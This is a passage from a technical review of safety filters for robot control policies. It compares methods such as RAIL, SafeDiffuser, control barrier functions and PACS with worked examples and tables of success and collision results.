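An action can pass the check and still leave the robot with no good way to continue. To prevent this, Yüksel and Aksaray train a second policy solely to satisfy the rule, such as reaching a charger within 60 steps. The filter keeps an action from the main policy only if the robot could take it, switch to the second policy, and still satisfy the rule. They prove that the robot then always complies if the motion model is exact and the second policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position.

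They tested three navigation models in a simulated house. Each robot had to find a laptop, and the rule required it to visit three areas within 180 steps while avoiding two others. The unmodified models never complied, as expected, since they had no information about the rule. With the filter, all three complied in all 200 runs per setting. The table shows how often they also found the laptop, using second policies trained in two different ways.

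| Navigation model | No filter | Filter, funnel-based second policy | Filter, TGPO second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, trained by imitation | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer, trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe, trained by both | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The model trained only by imitation lost the most. Yüksel and Aksaray think this happened because the filter changes which situations the robot gets into, and imitation-trained policies cope poorly outside their demonstrations. The three models differ in other ways too, but the result is a warning that a filter can enforce its rule perfectly and still stop a behaviour-cloned policy from completing its task.

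Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, ask whether the main policy itself could finish safely after a given action. In its simplest form, their ideal rule is

new probability of a ∝ p(a) · P(the policy finishes safely after a)

If the policy is equally likely to choose left or right, but would finish safely 5% of the time after left and 90% after right, the rule picks right about 95% of the time. Calculating these chances exactly would require simulating many futures at every step, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough score based on what has happened recently. It reconsiders an action only when there is a warning sign, such as the policy repeating a move that has just failed, so it misses dead ends that cause no warning.

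The VICS-G paper compares VICS-G with its own adaptation of the softer SafeDec method in six simulated settings. The adapted SafeDec lowered the safety cost, a running total of unsafe events, by 36% to 88%, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Its runs were also shorter, so part of the lower cost came from ending early. VICS-G lowered the cost by only 2% to 58%, but its success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. The score for future prospects may have contributed little to VICS-G's results. In a separate test in the setting where VICS-G reduced the cost most, adding this score to the rest of the method worsened cost, violations and success.

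### Changing the denoising process

A diffusion or flow head forms its action over several steps, so engineers can intervene before the action is complete. Guidance nudges the action at each step, usually along the gradient of an estimated safety score. This shifts probability away from unsafe actions without ruling them out. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) tested guidance in a simulated maze, using a network that estimated the probability of safety. The share of movements that hit a wall fell only from 5.2% to 4.6%.

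Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, impose a constraint instead of a push. They describe the safe set with a function b(x) that is zero or positive when a planned state x is safe. After each ordinary denoising step, the method finds the smallest change to that step for which

(db/dx) · u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

Here u is the rate at which the step changes x, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition forces an unsafe x towards safety and limits how fast a safe x can approach the boundary. Xiao and colleagues prove that the finished plan satisfies the constraint "with almost probability 1". The proof covers the planned states at separate moments, so safety between those moments depends on a lower-level controller. Safety also depends on the real robot following the plan.

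For the steering example, we can use b(a) = a² − 0.25, which is negative in the crash range, and set α(b) = b. At a = 0.4, the condition requires a rate of at least 0.11 away from the obstacle. At a = 0.01 it requires about 12.5, and at exactly 0 no rate satisfies it, because the slope of b is zero there. The constraint therefore has the same weak point as the nearest-action filter. Its advantage is that it acts during denoising. If it moves a partly denoised command to +0.5, the remaining steps can still move it to +1, where the demonstrations are. A filter that acts after denoising leaves the command at +0.5.

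Intervening too early causes a different problem. The plan is mostly noise at the start, so one position may lie to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right. The constraint stops positions on the safe side of the boundary from crossing back, so the plan can get stuck with positions on both sides of the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues call such cases local traps. Two of their three versions loosen the constraint at first and tighten it towards the end, so that the plan can settle on one route first.

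Römer and colleagues, whose safety checker for action chunks was described earlier, say that constrained denoising takes so much computation that it has been limited to simple systems or to planning in advance. Researchers are still working on faster and more capable versions. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) combine barrier constraints with a controller that uses a model of the robot to refine the path at every denoising step. They report better safety and success than earlier methods in simulations with moving obstacles, and they also ran the method on a physical arm. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) apply constraints to the flow heads of large robot models.

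### Control barrier functions and unfamiliar states

The function b in SafeDiffuser comes from control theory, where engineers apply it to the robot's motion instead of to denoising. A control barrier function is a function b of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe, and for which some available command always satisfies

rate of change of b + α(b) ≥ 0

Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter sends the robot the one closest to the policy's proposal. The robot stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safe state and the model of its motion is accurate.

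For example, let b be the robot's distance from a person minus a required clearance, and let α(b) = b, with b in metres and time in seconds. If b is 0.1 metres, the robot can approach the person at no more than 0.1 metres a second. Suppose the policy proposes moving at 0.3 metres a second towards the person and 0.3 sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because sideways movement doesn't reduce the distance at that moment. The robot is safe, but its direction has turned by about 27 degrees, so it leaves the path the policy planned.

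The policy learned only from states that demonstrators visited. If they never swerved around a moving hand, a safety filter that makes the arm swerve can take it out of distribution, where training has done little to determine the policy's output. The policy may then propose a poor or unsafe action, which can cause the filter to intervene again.

A filter that pushes a vehicle to a safer position can also undo the policy's choice of mode. In the earlier example, the vehicle moved 10 centimetres to the left after its first query, and 88% of demonstrators at its new position were going left. If a filter pushes the vehicle back to the centre, the share going left returns to half, and a policy without memory may choose right.

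### A stopping plan behind every movement

The filter in *RAIL*, by Jung and colleagues, makes sure that the robot can always stop. While the robot carries out one part of a chunk, the filter examines the next part in two stages:

1. It calculates a region that is certain to contain the whole arm throughout the movement, including between the separate commands, and tests whether the region touches an obstacle.
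2. It looks for a stopping movement that the robot could safely begin when that part of the chunk ends.

If both stages succeed, the robot carries out the next part and stores the new stopping movement. Otherwise it follows the stopping movement it already had stored. The guarantee requires accurate information about the robot and all the objects, a limit on how fast the joints accelerate, and a prediction of what the policy will observe next. In the test on a real arm, the researchers also assumed that obstacles stay still.

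In simulation, an arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered table and put it in a bin. A run counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task without breaking any safety condition. These are averages over five training runs with 50 trials each:

| Policy | Success | Safe success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
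| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The filter removed all collisions. It lowered the diffusion policy's overall success but raised its safe success, because some tasks that the policy had completed by pushing through the clutter could also be done without collisions. ACT's safe success fell slightly. The difference between the two policies' heads may explain these results. In one of the diffusion runs, the policy proposed unsafe plans repeatedly until the filter accepted one, whereas ACT always gives the same chunk for the same observation. Jung and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the filter's effect varied widely between versions of both policies. With diffusion, the filter nearly doubled run length, which suggests that the policy and the filter often conflicted.

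### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues designed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) to avoid that conflict. It changes the robot's speed along its path but not the path itself. In the earlier example, it would reduce both parts of the velocity from 0.3 to 0.1 metres a second, so the arm would slow down without turning.

The method works as follows:

1. It converts the policy's action chunk into a series of joint positions.
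2. It plans the fastest smooth movement through all of them that respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
3. At every safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next short piece of this movement and adds a braking movement along the same path.
4. Reachability analysis calculates everywhere the robot could be during the combined movement, and everywhere a person or object could be.
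5. If the combined movement passes the check, the robot carries out the next piece. If it fails, the robot follows the last braking movement that passed.

The robot always has a braking movement that has already passed the check, so if it starts safely, it stays safe. This proof assumes known limits on how fast people move, how fast people and objects accelerate, how large the sensor errors are, how late the measurements arrive, and how far the robot strays from its planned movement.

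An action can count as safe under either of two rules. Under the separation rule, the robot must be stationary whenever contact is possible, though a person could still walk into it. Under the force-limiting rule, contact is acceptable if the robot's kinetic energy is below a threshold for injury. In the tests, this threshold was 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away and 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap.

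Braking works only if slowing down doesn't give the policy inputs unlike its training data. Römer and colleagues therefore recommend giving the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds. In their simulations, however, the policy received the two latest positions, which together reveal speed, so braking could have produced unfamiliar inputs.

They tested PACS on three robomimic tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut), with a ball moving across the table as an extra hazard. The table gives success rates over 100 runs:

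| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS controller, filter switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, separation rule | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, force-limiting rule | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The safety filter doesn't explain the drop from 0.91 to about 0.7, since success was already down to 0.70 with the filter off (second row). PACS controls the joints directly, while the policy's actions describe movements of the hand. Römer and colleagues think that small errors in converting one to the other caused most of the loss. Braking made no clear difference. Planning through the whole chunk did matter, because a version that handled one action at a time averaged only 0.41 and 0.44 under the two rules.

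The barrier function's average of 0.04 fits the argument about leaving the path, but it comes from one implementation, which other engineers might have tuned better. The gap was smaller on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. Over 30 runs each, PACS succeeded 80% of the time and the barrier function 43%. Recorded paths from that test show the barrier function pushing the arm into areas the demonstrations didn't cover.

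PACS keeps the robot on the path of the current chunk, but the robot may still switch routes between chunks. On the real arm, the policy produced a new chunk after every six actions, about every 0.2 seconds, and a sampling head could choose a different mode each time. Braking also works better for people and moving objects than for fixed obstacles, which stay in the path. Römer and colleagues leave planning around fixed obstacles to future work.
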